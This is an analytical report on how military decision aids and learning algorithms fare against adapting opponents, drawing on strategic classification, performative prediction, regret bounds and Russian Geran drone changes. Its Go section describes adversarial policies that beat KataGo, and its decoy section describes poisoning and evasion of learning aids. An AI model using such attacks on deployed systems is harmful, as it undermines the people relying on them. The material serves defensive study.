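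In the drone case, the aid is the Jury and the drone's operators are the Contestant. Suppose the aid treats any drone slower than 140 km/h as a scout and assigns no interceptors to it. Scouts normally fly at 100 km/h and attack drones at 180. If each km/h of slowing down reduces the operators' payoff by 0.04, they can slow an attack drone to 139 km/h for a loss of 1.64, and it will pass as a scout. The aid can prevent this by lowering its threshold to 90 km/h. The operators would then lose just over 3.6 by disguising an attack drone, which is more than the disguise is worth, while a scout could still qualify for a loss of just over 0.4.

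The new threshold works only if the aid's designers have estimated the cost of changing speed about right. If the true cost were 0.02 per km/h, an attack drone could slow to below 90 km/h at a cost of a little over 1.8, and the disguise would be worthwhile again. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient, nearly optimal method for a class of simple cost functions that includes this one. For cost functions in general, they proved that even finding an approximately optimal classifier is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

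They also tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer gives something up by changing a message, because a message without its link to malware no longer does its job. Their classifier beat a standard one even when spammers changed little and its assumptions about what they gave up were badly wrong. This is encouraging for defenders, who can only guess what an enemy workshop gives up by changing a design, although the test used modeled responses rather than those of real spammers.

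### Performative prediction

A forecast can also change the thing it forecasts, which researchers call performative prediction. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts an empty road. Drivers switch to that road and fill it, which makes the forecast wrong. Similarly, if a military staff predicts that drones will come from the north and moves its interceptors there, the enemy has a reason to attack from the south.

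A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. In symbols, if D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ, a stable model θ* satisfies

θ* = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θ*))

where Risk is the average loss. Retraining on data collected under a stable model gives the same model back.

Suppose the staff forecasts that a share x of the drones will take the northern route, and places its interceptors accordingly. The enemy responds by sending a share of 0.75 − 0.5x that way. If the first forecast is 90%, only 30% of the drones come from the north. The staff then forecasts 30%, and 60% come. The next two shares are 45% and 52.5%. Each error is half the size of the last, and the forecasts settle at the stable point of 50%.

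If the enemy responds more strongly, sending a share of 1 − x of the drones when the forecast is x, a forecast of 90% brings 10% of them and a forecast of 10% brings 90%. A forecast of 50% would be stable, but the staff can retrain forever without getting closer to it.

Perdomo and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper that founded the field, gives the general condition. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

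ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity, or how far the data can move for a given change in the model. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least γ as the model's parameters change, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope changes with the data. For half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition is ε < 1. The first enemy has a sensitivity of 0.5 and meets this condition, while the second has a sensitivity of 1 and does not. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), retraining isn't guaranteed to converge if any of these assumptions fails. Neural network losses generally don't meet the curvature assumption.

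A cleverer procedure may not help much. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that when the response is even slightly stronger than the condition allows, finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Computer scientists think no efficient method exists for finding one in general games. This result describes the worst case for models with many parameters. The route example has only one, x, and setting x equal to 1 − x solves it.

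A stable model can also be a bad one. If HYDRA overestimates a missile's range, for example, the routes are longer than necessary, but the model is stable because every aircraft returns as predicted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

The basic theory also assumes that using the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails if the enemy fits a better engine in June, because the forecast that was stable in May now leads to a different attack.

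### What the Hedge algorithm guarantees

The Hedge algorithm chooses among plans without assuming anything about how the enemy behaves. If there are 100 plans for defending the depot, it first gives each the same weight. Before each encounter, it picks a plan at random, with probability proportional to the plan's weight. Afterwards, it assigns every plan a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 might mean the depot is undamaged and 1 that it is destroyed. It then multiplies each plan's weight by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η sets how quickly poor plans lose weight.

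Theorists measure the result by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the single plan that would have done best over all the encounters. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves that with K plans and T encounters the expected regret is at most

ln K/η + ηT/2

A tighter standard analysis replaces the second term with ηT/8. The sum is then smallest when η = √(8 ln K/T), which gives

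regret ≤ √(T × ln K/2)

With 100 plans and 50 encounters, Hedge's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed plan by at most about 10.7, or 0.21 per encounter. After 500 encounters, the limit per encounter falls to 0.07.

Random choice is essential to this guarantee. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (2013) shows how badly a staff can do by always using the plan with the best record so far. If two plans take turns to fail, the plan with the better record can nearly always be the one about to fail. Over 50 encounters, the staff would lose almost 50 times, while either plan alone would have lost about 25 times. Hedge would lose no more than about 29 times on average.

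According to *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018), no algorithm can improve on the rate at which this worst-case bound grows, though learners often do much better on easier problems. However, the bound only limits how much worse the learner does than the best fixed plan. If every fixed plan loses the depot 60% of the time, a learner can have very low regret and still lose it 65% of the time.

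Hedge also requires the result each of the 100 plans would have had in every encounter, but a staff sees only the result of the plan it used. A related algorithm, EXP3, needs just that one result. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives EXP3's regret bound as √(7TK ln K). With 100 plans, that bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.21 per encounter only after about 70,000 encounters. A staff can estimate the missing results by simulation, but the estimates depend on the simulation's assumptions about the drone.

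### When the best plan keeps changing

The best fixed plan is a poor standard if the enemy keeps changing, because there may be no single plan that does well for long. Theorists therefore also compare the learner with the best sequence of plans. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) notes that comparing it with every possible sequence would be unfair, so researchers limit how many times the sequence can switch plans. *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) describes a version of Hedge, called fixed share, that has a good bound on how far the learner can fall behind such a sequence.

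The cost of each change can be estimated by treating every sequence as a separate plan. With m changes, there are

N = C(T − 1, m) × K × (K − 1)^m

sequences, where C(T − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose when the changes happen. Putting N in place of K in the Hedge bound gives these limits on the average excess loss for 100 plans.

| How often the best plan changes | After 50 encounters | After 500 encounters |
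|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Four times in total | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Every ten encounters | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Every encounter | No useful limit | No useful limit |

If the enemy changes four times and then stops, the learner can still catch up. If the enemy changes every ten encounters, the limit stays at about 0.6 however long the campaign lasts. If the best plan changes at every encounter, the formula gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed 1.

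These limits still leave out the enemy's reactions to the learner. Arora and colleagues point out that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when the enemy reacts, because it compares the learner's loss with what another plan would have lost against the same enemy actions, even though those actions were responses to the plans the learner actually used. They propose policy regret instead, which compares the learner's loss with what it would have lost if it had used the other plan from the start and the enemy had responded to that plan.

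Suppose the defenders use a new jammer in the first encounter, and the enemy responds by fitting every drone with a better radio that makes all 100 plans fail from then on. Ordinary regret is close to zero, because no other plan would have helped after the first encounter. But if keeping the jammer off would have saved the depot in every encounter, the policy regret after 50 encounters is about 49. Arora and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an enemy with unlimited memory.

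They also show that the problem becomes manageable if the enemy responds only to the learner's last few actions. The learner then keeps each plan for several encounters before judging it, so that most of the results reflect the enemy's response to that plan. This slows learning, because a learner choosing among fixed plans needs eight times as many encounters to halve the bound on average regret, compared with four times for ordinary regret. The assumption doesn't hold if the enemy has made a permanent change, such as replacing a radio.

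### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Experiments with the board game Go show how an opponent can exploit a program that is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Each adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could feed positions to KataGo's neural network and read the output, but had no access to the network's parameters.

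The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo, when KataGo did not search ahead, by getting it to end the game early. The researchers added a rule to KataGo that prevented this, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the new version. They then trained a second adversary, which learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The second adversary was trained with about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it still loses to human amateurs.

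KataGo's developers then added positions from the ring attack to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested newer versions of this defence and two other defences. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network design with a vision transformer, in case the original design was the cause of the weakness. The table gives results from both papers. A program that makes more search visits examines more possible continuations before each move.

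| Go program | Adversary | Search visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo retrained on the attack, 2023 | Original ring attack | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
| KataGo retrained on the attack, 2023 | Attack retrained in response | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo with further retraining, May 2024 | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
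| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

After the nine rounds, KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 visits but only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a fixed attack takes little computing power compared with creating it. But KataGo's defences worked poorly against new versions of the ring attack, even though a human who understands one version can easily avoid the others.

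The newest network in these tests dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to today's Go programs. They also don't transfer directly to war. The adversaries could practise against an exact copy of a program that never changed during their training, whereas an enemy would normally have to learn a headquarters' decision aid's weaknesses from a few real battles, or from a captured or publicly available model. However, an enemy can also introduce new weapons, such as missiles on a boat, which the fixed pieces of Go don't allow. In war too, a high average success rate or a high confidence figure is weak evidence of how software will perform against someone looking for its worst case.

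### Decoys and staged behaviour

An enemy can also influence what the software learns by controlling what observers see. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (Arif, 2025), an article on The Forge, a site run by Australia's Department of Defence, distinguishes poisoning, which corrupts the data a model learns from, from evasion, which gives a trained model a misleading input. Using a decoy to draw an interceptor is evasion. If staff record the decoy as a real attack drone and retrain on that record, the decoy also poisons the next model.

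Suppose defenders have engaged 50 drones with one interceptor each. Thirty were slow decoys, which an interceptor brings down 80% of the time, and 20 were attack drones, which it brings down 20% of the time. The defenders would record 28 successes, a rate of 56%. A planner using that rate would assign three interceptors to each drone to reach a 90% chance of success, but three interceptors have only a 49% chance of bringing down an attack drone.

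An opponent can distort what an aid learns by staging a drone's behaviour, even if every track is accurate. Suppose a drone that normally flies at 240 km/h makes three flights at 180 km/h. An aid that gives half the weight to each new flight would lower its speed estimate to about 188 km/h, while an aid that gives each new flight a tenth of the weight would lower its estimate only to about 224 km/h. The second aid is harder to mislead, but it would also take longer to detect a real change in the drone. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) describes the same trade-off in cybersecurity, where a more adaptable classifier is also easier to manipulate.

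*On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021) discusses versions of Hedge for losses that are mostly random but that an adversary can partly falsify. The regret bounds grow with the total amount of falsification. A few false records therefore do limited harm, but a steady supply can keep the learner wrong.

An enemy can hardly fake a 600 km flight that is tracked continuously, but it can easily fly a drone thirty times without the missile it can carry. Staff should therefore trust measured physical performance more than the apparent absence of a capability. A drone's appearance is also weaker evidence than its measured performance, because a dummy missile can suggest a capability the drone lacks.

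Checking one source against another also helps. The Forge article recommends varied, independent sensors, so that an attack on one channel does not disable the whole system. A decoy might resemble an attack drone on radar, but its wreckage will contain no warhead. Feldman and colleagues similarly recommend using several different models, because an enemy who has studied one cannot rely on the others making the same mistakes.

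### What a change costs the opponent

Learning can still be useful when the enemy responds to it, because each change takes resources and some lessons may therefore stay valid. In Hardt and colleagues' game, the Contestant leaves its features alone when a change costs more than it gains.

If drones cost $50,000 each and 30% reach their targets, each hit costs about $167,000. A modification that raises the share to 40% lowers the cost per hit only if it adds less than about $16,700 to the cost of each drone. If the modification is rushed and makes one drone in ten fail on the way, only 36% reach their targets, and the added cost must stay below $10,000. The enemy may also have to stop a production line, retrain crews and decide what to do with hundreds of drones already in storage.

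These costs give the defenders time to use what they have learned, but how much time depends on what the enemy changes. A new engine requires a supplier and test flights, while a new route may take only a few minutes to program. The defenders' knowledge of the drone's top speed is therefore likely to stay accurate longer than their knowledge of where it will appear. Cost also deters an enemy less when hitting a particular target matters more to them than keeping the average cost per hit low.

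### Limits that physics sets

An enemy can't change the relation between energy, weight and distance. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to base forecasts on such relations. It distinguishes causal features, which produce the outcome, from spurious ones, which are only correlated with it. A classifier can remain accurate when people change a causal feature to influence it, because the outcome changes too, but changing a spurious feature alters that feature's relation to the outcome.

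An enemy can fool a classifier that learned a drone's old colour by repainting the drone, because paint is a spurious feature that does not affect range. Fuel is a causal feature, so removing it to make the drone look short-ranged really does shorten its range. To reach 600 km, the 10 kg battery drone whose range could not exceed about 410 km would need a better battery, less weight or less drag, however well its owner understood the defenders' software.

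Planners can use such limits to choose a plan whose worst result is acceptable. If a plan protects the depot against every range from 180 to 450 km, the enemy gains nothing by moving from one end of that span to the other. Such a plan usually takes many resources, because planners must prepare for performance that the drone may not have. The plan also covers only the dangers its planners thought to include.

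The Go results show that limits on an opponent's options do not by themselves prevent defeat. The rules of Go restrict a player far more than physics restricts a drone builder, but the adversaries still beat KataGo because it misjudged legal positions. A decision aid has to check its plans against the full range of possible cases, including those that are rare in its records.

### Hiding what the defenders have learned

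Defenders can also try to keep their software's conclusions secret, so that the enemy doesn't know what to change. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because information can leak and outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions. For example, an enemy can learn to fly its drones low, without seeing the software, if the low-flying ones keep getting through while the high-flying ones are lost.

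Secrecy can increase the learner's errors. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) studied people who cannot see the current classifier and respond to a weighted average of earlier ones, where a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly they forget. In the worst case, the learner makes 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes as it would if it published the classifier, or ten times as many when γ is 0.9. In other cases, the multiplier is the number of different starting points that people can make look the same. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) points out that a learner that hides its classifier also no longer knows what the other side believes, which makes the other side's response harder to predict.

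Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, found that releasing some information can improve accuracy, because it can help qualified applicants pass without helping unqualified ones enough to pass too. These findings are a weak argument for openness in war, because defenders have little reason to help an enemy drone pass, whereas a university wants good applicants to succeed. Shao and colleagues' worst cases also apply to learners that choose without randomness.

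Choosing at random can keep a decision unpredictable even after the enemy has worked out the method. If the defenders toss a coin to decide whether to put their interceptors on the northern or southern route, an enemy who knows about the coin still can't tell which route is open tonight. This works only if the enemy cannot see the interceptors before launching.

The defenders can also save a discovery for when it matters most. If they learn that a jammer cuts the drone's radio link and use it against every raid, the enemy has a strong reason to replace the radio. Saving the jammer for raids that threaten the depot may keep it effective for longer, but more drones will get through elsewhere, and the staff will have fewer chances to check that it still works.

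## How long the learning cycle takes in the field

Defenders can use what they learn about a drone only until its owner changes it. If builders fit a new radio every six weeks, and the defenders need five weeks to find a jammer setting that cuts its link, the setting works for one week. In those five weeks, somebody has to notice the new radio, collect data on it, label the data, update the software, test the update and distribute it to the units that need it. Published times exist for some of these steps, but they come from different systems in different countries. There seem to be no published times for labelling or testing.

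### From the first sighting to the update

Ukraine's military intelligence agency (GUR) described the jet-powered Geran-4 within four weeks of its first combat use. *Ukraine’s Intelligence Reveals Russia’s New Jet-Powered Geran-4 Drone Built to Evade Interceptors* (Khomenko, 2026) relays GUR's account that Russia test-launched the drone before January 2026 and began using it in combat in May. GUR published the drone's dimensions, engines, speed, range and warheads on 25 May, but it may have had the figures earlier, so four weeks is an upper limit. The published range of 450 km was out of date by mid-August, when a jet drone flew about twice as far.

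Collecting data can take hours or weeks. *General AI* (The Insider, 2026) describes military information flowing through dozens of systems that often cannot share it quickly, so commanders wait hours or even days to act. When a drone is rare, most of the delay comes from waiting for it to fly. *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (Euromaidan Press) reports that Ukrainian air defences recorded about 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025, or three to four a week. At that rate, observing twenty flights takes about six weeks. In August 2026 Russia launched more than 2,500, or about twenty every six hours. But flights in the same raid share the same wind and often the same targets, so twenty tracks from one night provide less information about the drone than twenty from different weeks.

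The Canary (2026), a British news site, quotes the British Army as saying that AI needs "thousands of images" before it can reliably identify objects on a battlefield. If labelling a drone's position in one image takes 20 seconds, one person can label 3,000 images in about 17 hours, and five people can do it in an afternoon. Identifying the drone's variant may take much longer if the staff have to wait for a wreck to examine.

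The best figures on how long it takes to update a model come from the US Navy's underwater drones. *DoD using AI, machine learning to speed up improvements to uncrewed vehicles* (Taylor, 2024) reports that operators of one type used to take the software out of the vehicle and mail it to engineers, who sent it back six months later. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, then set up Project AMMO to keep mine-recognition models current. Domino Data Lab, which sells software to the project, says that retraining fell from 12 months to six days, and deployment to the vehicles from six months to six days. The shipping news site gCaptain reports a Navy figure of less than a week for deployment, which is consistent with Domino's.

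The Defense Innovation Unit's *Arize Ai*, which describes another company's tools for AMMO, includes validation in the update process, along with monitoring, data extraction and retraining. The published times do not show how much of the six days is spent on validation.

Distributing an update can be very quick if the vehicle has a data link. AMMO's engineers send new models to the underwater drones when the drones surface. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports that in a test on an E-3G, a large radar aircraft, a crew took minutes to finish an update process that used to take days or months.

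### Ukraine's combat data platform

Ukraine has built the largest publicly described collection of labelled combat images. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* describes Avengers Labs, a platform with 5 million annotated frames, which are still images with the targets marked and named. Most of the frames come from DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' battle-management system. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including Shahed attack drones. A detector trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, according to the ministry, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate or separate figures for each target type, so the detector could do much worse on a newly fielded drone.

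To use Avengers Labs, a company must have no owners, managers or businesses tied to Russia, be free of sanctions, and not operate in occupied territory. It can train a model inside the platform but cannot download the images. LB.ua's *Британські оборонні компанії отримають доступ до української ШІ-платформи Avengers Labs* (2026) reports that more than 30 Ukrainian firms train models there and that three of the resulting products are in combat use. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* reports that more than 100 firms use a related platform, Brave1 Dataroom. That platform began with visual and thermal images for interceptor drones.

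Foreign access has taken longer. Ukraine's defence minister announced on 12 March 2026 that allies could train their models on the data (Reuters, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*, 2026). Britain signed an agreement on 24 August (UK government, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*). A month later, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen firms to submit proposals (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). LB.ua expected the selection to take several weeks and Ukrainian export-control checks to follow.

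British firms were still applying for approval 28 weeks after the March announcement. In that time the Geran-4 had entered combat and its known range had roughly doubled. But a firm needs this approval only once, so the delay does not recur with every new drone.

Another delay does recur, because Ukraine anonymises the data and holds it back to protect its troops. It has not published how long this takes. If the delay were three weeks and the enemy changed a drone every six weeks, an outside firm would get its first image of each variant halfway through that variant's life.

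A model can learn to recognise a drone from images with a box drawn around it. The images do not show how much fuel was in the tank or where the flight began, so 5 million of them could leave a model with no basis for estimating range. Annotators can mark a missile on a rail, but not a warhead inside the fuselage. According to Livingstone, the platform also holds sensor data on millions of detections. If those records kept their times and places, two detections of the same drone 40 km and ten minutes apart would give a speed of 240 km/h, but anonymising the records may remove those details.

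Britain may want the data for more than recognition. A defence source told Janes that Britain was considering the data for "decision support and target identification functions". Ukraine is also developing SPECTR, a staff tool that would analyse combat data and forecast enemy actions, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Британия испытает ИИ для дронов на украинской платформе Avengers Labs*. To forecast whether a new drone can reach a depot, such a tool would need complete flight tracks and wreckage reports as well as the pictures.

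### Rewriting electronic-warfare files

Electronic warfare has the best-documented learning cycle. An aircraft's jammer uses a mission data file, which lists known enemy signals and the countermeasure for each. When a radar starts sending a new signal, engineers have to rewrite the file. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing does this for the US Air Force.

In September 2023 the wing's commander, Colonel Joshua Koslov, told reporters that the Air Force had updated F-15s and B-52s every three months, and that his "moonshot" was three hours. Within those three hours, according to Breaking Defense (2023), a front-line unit has to send its recordings to the wing, where people and AI software have to analyse the signal, work out how to retune the jammers, and write new files in several formats for different equipment. Koslov's successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, said the older updates were even less frequent,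 "maybe annually or semi-annually", in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

By June 2024, according to Koslov, the wing could update more than half of its 70 systems in three hours (*US Air Force Nears Breakthrough in Rapid Electronic Warfare Updates*, 2024). He did not say which ones. Breaking Defense thought they were probably the newest, which can receive software by radio. It thought the custom work for decades-old electronics would be much harder to finish in three hours.

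The F-35 figures suggest that the three-hour claim did not cover everything. Fenner declined to give the current cycle time, but the same magazine article quotes an October 2024 Navy release saying that one of the wing's squadrons had halved the production time for the Marine Corps' F-35 files and "cut days off" it. Production must therefore still have taken days.

Three hours is also a goal for "prioritized threats" (DefenseScoop, 2024), measured from when a sensor picks up the signal. The wing cannot start work on a signal that its owner is saving for wartime.

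Signals are easier to learn than most facts about a drone. A clean recording of a radio link contains its frequency and timing, so engineers may have most of what they need after one encounter. To learn the drone's range, they have to wait until it flies far, however quickly they can write a file. Quick updates in electronic warfare are therefore good evidence that a military can shorten the steps after collection, but not that it could learn the range of the depot drone in an afternoon.

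### Four years of changes to the Geran

The time defenders have depends on how often the opponent makes a change that matters. Russia's Geran drones provide the best public record of such changes. The dates in the table come from CSIS, except the date for decoys, which comes from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. The month for the Geran-4 comes from Khomenko, and the month for the Geran-5 comes from Sutea's *Shahed is evolving threat that will keep haunting Ukraine*.

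| Date | Change | Defence or problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Russian satellite-navigation antenna with four elements replaces the Iranian one | Jamming |
| November 2023 | Black paint | Observers at night |
| November 2023 | Mobile-phone modem taped to a tail fin | Air defences in unknown positions |
| By late July 2024 | Decoys fly alongside the Gerans | Limited supply of interceptors |
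| January 2025 | Chinese antenna with eight elements in a circle | Jamming |
| March 2025 | Sixteen elements in two rings | Jamming |
| June 2025 | Sixteen elements in a square | Jamming |
| Summer 2025 | Radios that relay signals from drone to drone | No live control from the ground |
| January 2026 | Geran-5, a jet shaped like a cruise missile | Interceptor drones |
| May 2026 | Geran-4, a jet with a stronger airframe | Interceptor drones |

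An antenna with more elements can cancel interference from more directions. According to CSIS, four elements let the drone resist three jammers, and eight let it resist seven. In the first half of 2025, a new version appeared every two to three months. A Ukrainian Air Force official claimed in early 2026 that jamming still neutralised nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks.

Other changes spread slowly. Ukrainian analysts thought the first taped-on modem was meant to report the drone's position, so that a lost signal would show where air defences had shot it down. By June 2025, 19 months after that first modem, almost every Geran carried a standard version. Once the Russians had settled on a design, they could deliver it quickly. On 15 October 2025, Ukraine shot down a drone whose satellite receiver the factory had fitted a week earlier.

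Ukraine's most successful recent response was the interceptor drone. According to Sutea, Ukraine built 100,000 in 2025, and they accounted for 70% of the Shaheds destroyed in January 2026. RUSI's *Octopus Adds an Additional Layer to Ukraine’s Air Defences* reports that Russia responded by flying Gerans low again, where background clutter makes them harder to intercept, and by trying jets that cross the area before an interceptor can climb to them.

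By July 2026, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman was putting the speed of Russia's jet-powered drones at up to 750 km/h, against 300 km/h for the interceptors (Aris, 2026, *Russia's jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptors*). Ukraine also had fighters, helicopters and propeller aircraft with machine guns. Its F-16s and Mirages had shot down well over 2,500 attack drones, but the flying hours were wearing out the F-16s, according to Breaking Defense's *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively* (2026).

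The main problem here was the lack of a suitable interceptor rather than a lack of warning. Russia first used a jet-powered Shahed, built in Iran, in January 2024, more than two years before jets arrived in large numbers. In August 2026 Ukraine was still looking for a cheap interceptor that could catch them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. A decision aid with the jets' speed in its threat library would have predicted that the existing interceptors would miss, but Ukraine would still have needed faster ones.

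Researchers who cover drones more broadly report a similar pace. Samuel Bendett, of the research organisation CNA, estimated that both sides develop new drones and counter-drone defences on a cycle of two weeks to three months, according to CEPA, a think tank. The trade site C-UAS Hub repeats a figure of six weeks for drone designs in Ukraine, but does not explain how it was calculated. According to GIS Reports' *Eyewitness to war*, Russia innovates more slowly than Ukraine and then fields the result in large numbers. That would help a learner, because each variant would stay in use longer and quickly produce many flights to observe.

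### The share of time an aid is up to date

A simple model connects the two speeds. Suppose a variant stays current for T weeks before another replaces it, and the defenders need L weeks to learn it. The aid is then out of date for the first L weeks of each variant's life and valid for the rest:

valid share = 1 − L/T, or zero if L is greater than T

With T = 6 and L = 4, the aid is valid for one third of the time. Cutting L to one week raises the share to five sixths. The table applies the formula to the range of cycle times Bendett gave. The 12-day row assumes the Navy's six days of deployment come after its six days of retraining.

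| Time to learn (L) | New variant every 2 weeks | Every 6 weeks | Every 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 1 week | 50% | 83% | 92% |
| 12 days | 14% | 71% | 87% |
| 4 weeks | 0% | 33% | 69% |
| 13 weeks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shortening the learning cycle (L) brings no benefit until it takes less time than a variant lasts (T). If variants last six weeks, a staff that cuts its cycle from 13 weeks to seven is still always out of date. Once the cycle is under six weeks, each further day the staff saves adds about 2.4 percentage points to the share of a variant's life during which it is up to date.

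The zeros are too low if changes come at irregular intervals. Suppose variants last six weeks on average, but a replacement is equally likely on any day, however old the current variant is. Some variants then last three months and others a few days. The valid share becomes e^(−L/T), which is 51% for a four-week cycle instead of 33%, and 85% for a one-week cycle instead of 83%. A staff that needs eight weeks would be up to date 26% of the time instead of 0%, because some variants last longer than eight weeks.

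Each fact about a drone also has its own T. In early 2025 a jamming table for the Geran might have stayed useful for two or three months. The airframe hardly changed from 2022 to 2026, so a detector that recognised its shape could have stayed useful for years, apart from problems such as the black paint. A planner that stores a date for each figure can treat the jamming table as stale and still use the shape.

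The model also assumes that the new variant completely replaces the old one, which is rare. RUSI's *Four Years On*, an account of the air war in July 2026, describes raids that mix propeller-driven Geran-2s, jet-powered Geran-3s and decoys. By Sutea's figures, Russia launched more than 54,000 Gerans and decoys in 2025, so the 180 jets were about one in 300. An aid with no data on jets would have been wrong about very few drones in 2025, but more than 2,500 times in August 2026.

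L has no upper limit if nobody notices the change. For example, if builders replace explosive with fuel, the defenders may not start learning until after an attack has burned the depot.

### Computation, data or approval

Suppose the staff near the depot need 28 days to learn a new variant. They spend three days noticing it, ten collecting tracks and wreckage, two labelling, one training the model, ten testing and two distributing the update. If variants last six weeks, training the model instantly would raise the valid share from 33% to 36%. Cutting a week from either collection or testing would raise it to 50%.

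These numbers are invented, but the published evidence also suggests that computation is seldom the slowest step. HYDRA, the planner that repaired its own model in simulated air strikes, needed at most 74 seconds for a search on an ordinary computer. The Navy took months to update its underwater drones partly because people were mailing software to each other. Breaking Defense reports that Koslov and other electronic warfare specialists credited streamlined procedures as well as new technology. The Air Force could sometimes move much faster just by relaxing the rules on data classification levels, because analysts and software could then share data more easily.

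RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* reaches a similar conclusion. It recommends better collection, standardisation and access to data, and says that updating mission data files in flight would require changes to existing policy. It also recommends more computing power on board aircraft. Computation still matters because a jammer that has to compute its own response in flight cannot rely on a data centre.

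Approval is the easiest of these delays for a government to shorten, but doing so helps only when the data already exists. Most of the delay in learning the depot drone's range comes from collecting data. Even if every approval took less than an hour, the military would still have to wait for a long flight or a wreck with an intact fuel tank.

### What a shorter test can cost

Cutting the test would save time, especially when accrediting a threat model can take months, but Russia's experience with antennas shows the risk. Between February and May 2024, Ukraine's monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77% to 97%. CSIS describes an apparent Russian technical report that attributes the rise to a flaw in the Kometa-R8 antenna. Its designers had apparently put two four-element units side by side, and the report recommended a circle of eight elements instead. A circular model was in use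 by January 2025. CSIS cannot confirm that the Gerans carried the flawed version, so the antenna may not explain the whole rise. If it does, a few weeks of trials against jammers might have spared Russia several months of heavy losses.

Russia could accept that kind of failure because its factories treat some of the drones they send into combat as experiments. If an antenna does not work, they lose a cheap drone with nobody on board. But a bad update to a defender's aid can lead a crew to fire at a friendly aircraft, or can leave a depot without interceptors. The defenders therefore have more reason to test than the attackers, even though both need to adapt quickly.

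The staff can put rough numbers on the choice. In the 28-day example, the test takes ten days. Suppose that 2% of updates still contain a serious fault after it. If the staff cut the test to three days, the whole cycle takes 21 days, and 20% of updates contain a fault. Count each day with a correct update as +1, each day while the staff wait as 0, and each day with a faulty update as −c, where c measures the harm. If variants last six weeks and nobody finds a fault before the next update, the average scores per day are

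long test: 1/3 × (0.98 − 0.02c)

short test: 1/2 × (0.80 − 0.20c)

The short test scores higher only if c is below about 0.8. If a faulty update does as much harm in a day as a correct one does good, the staff should keep the longer test, even though it leaves them out of date two thirds of the time. This assumes they know they are out of date and fall back on their own judgment. If they keep trusting the old figures, waiting also does harm, which strengthens the case for the shorter test.

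Some faults in a retrained model can be found within minutes. When Liu and colleagues retrained their drone classifier without old examples, its accuracy on the old types fell to zero, which a test on stored examples of those types would reveal. A rare error, such as labeling a friendly drone as hostile one time in 1,000, takes far more testing to find. By the rule of three, 300 trials without such an error show only that its rate is probably below about 1%.

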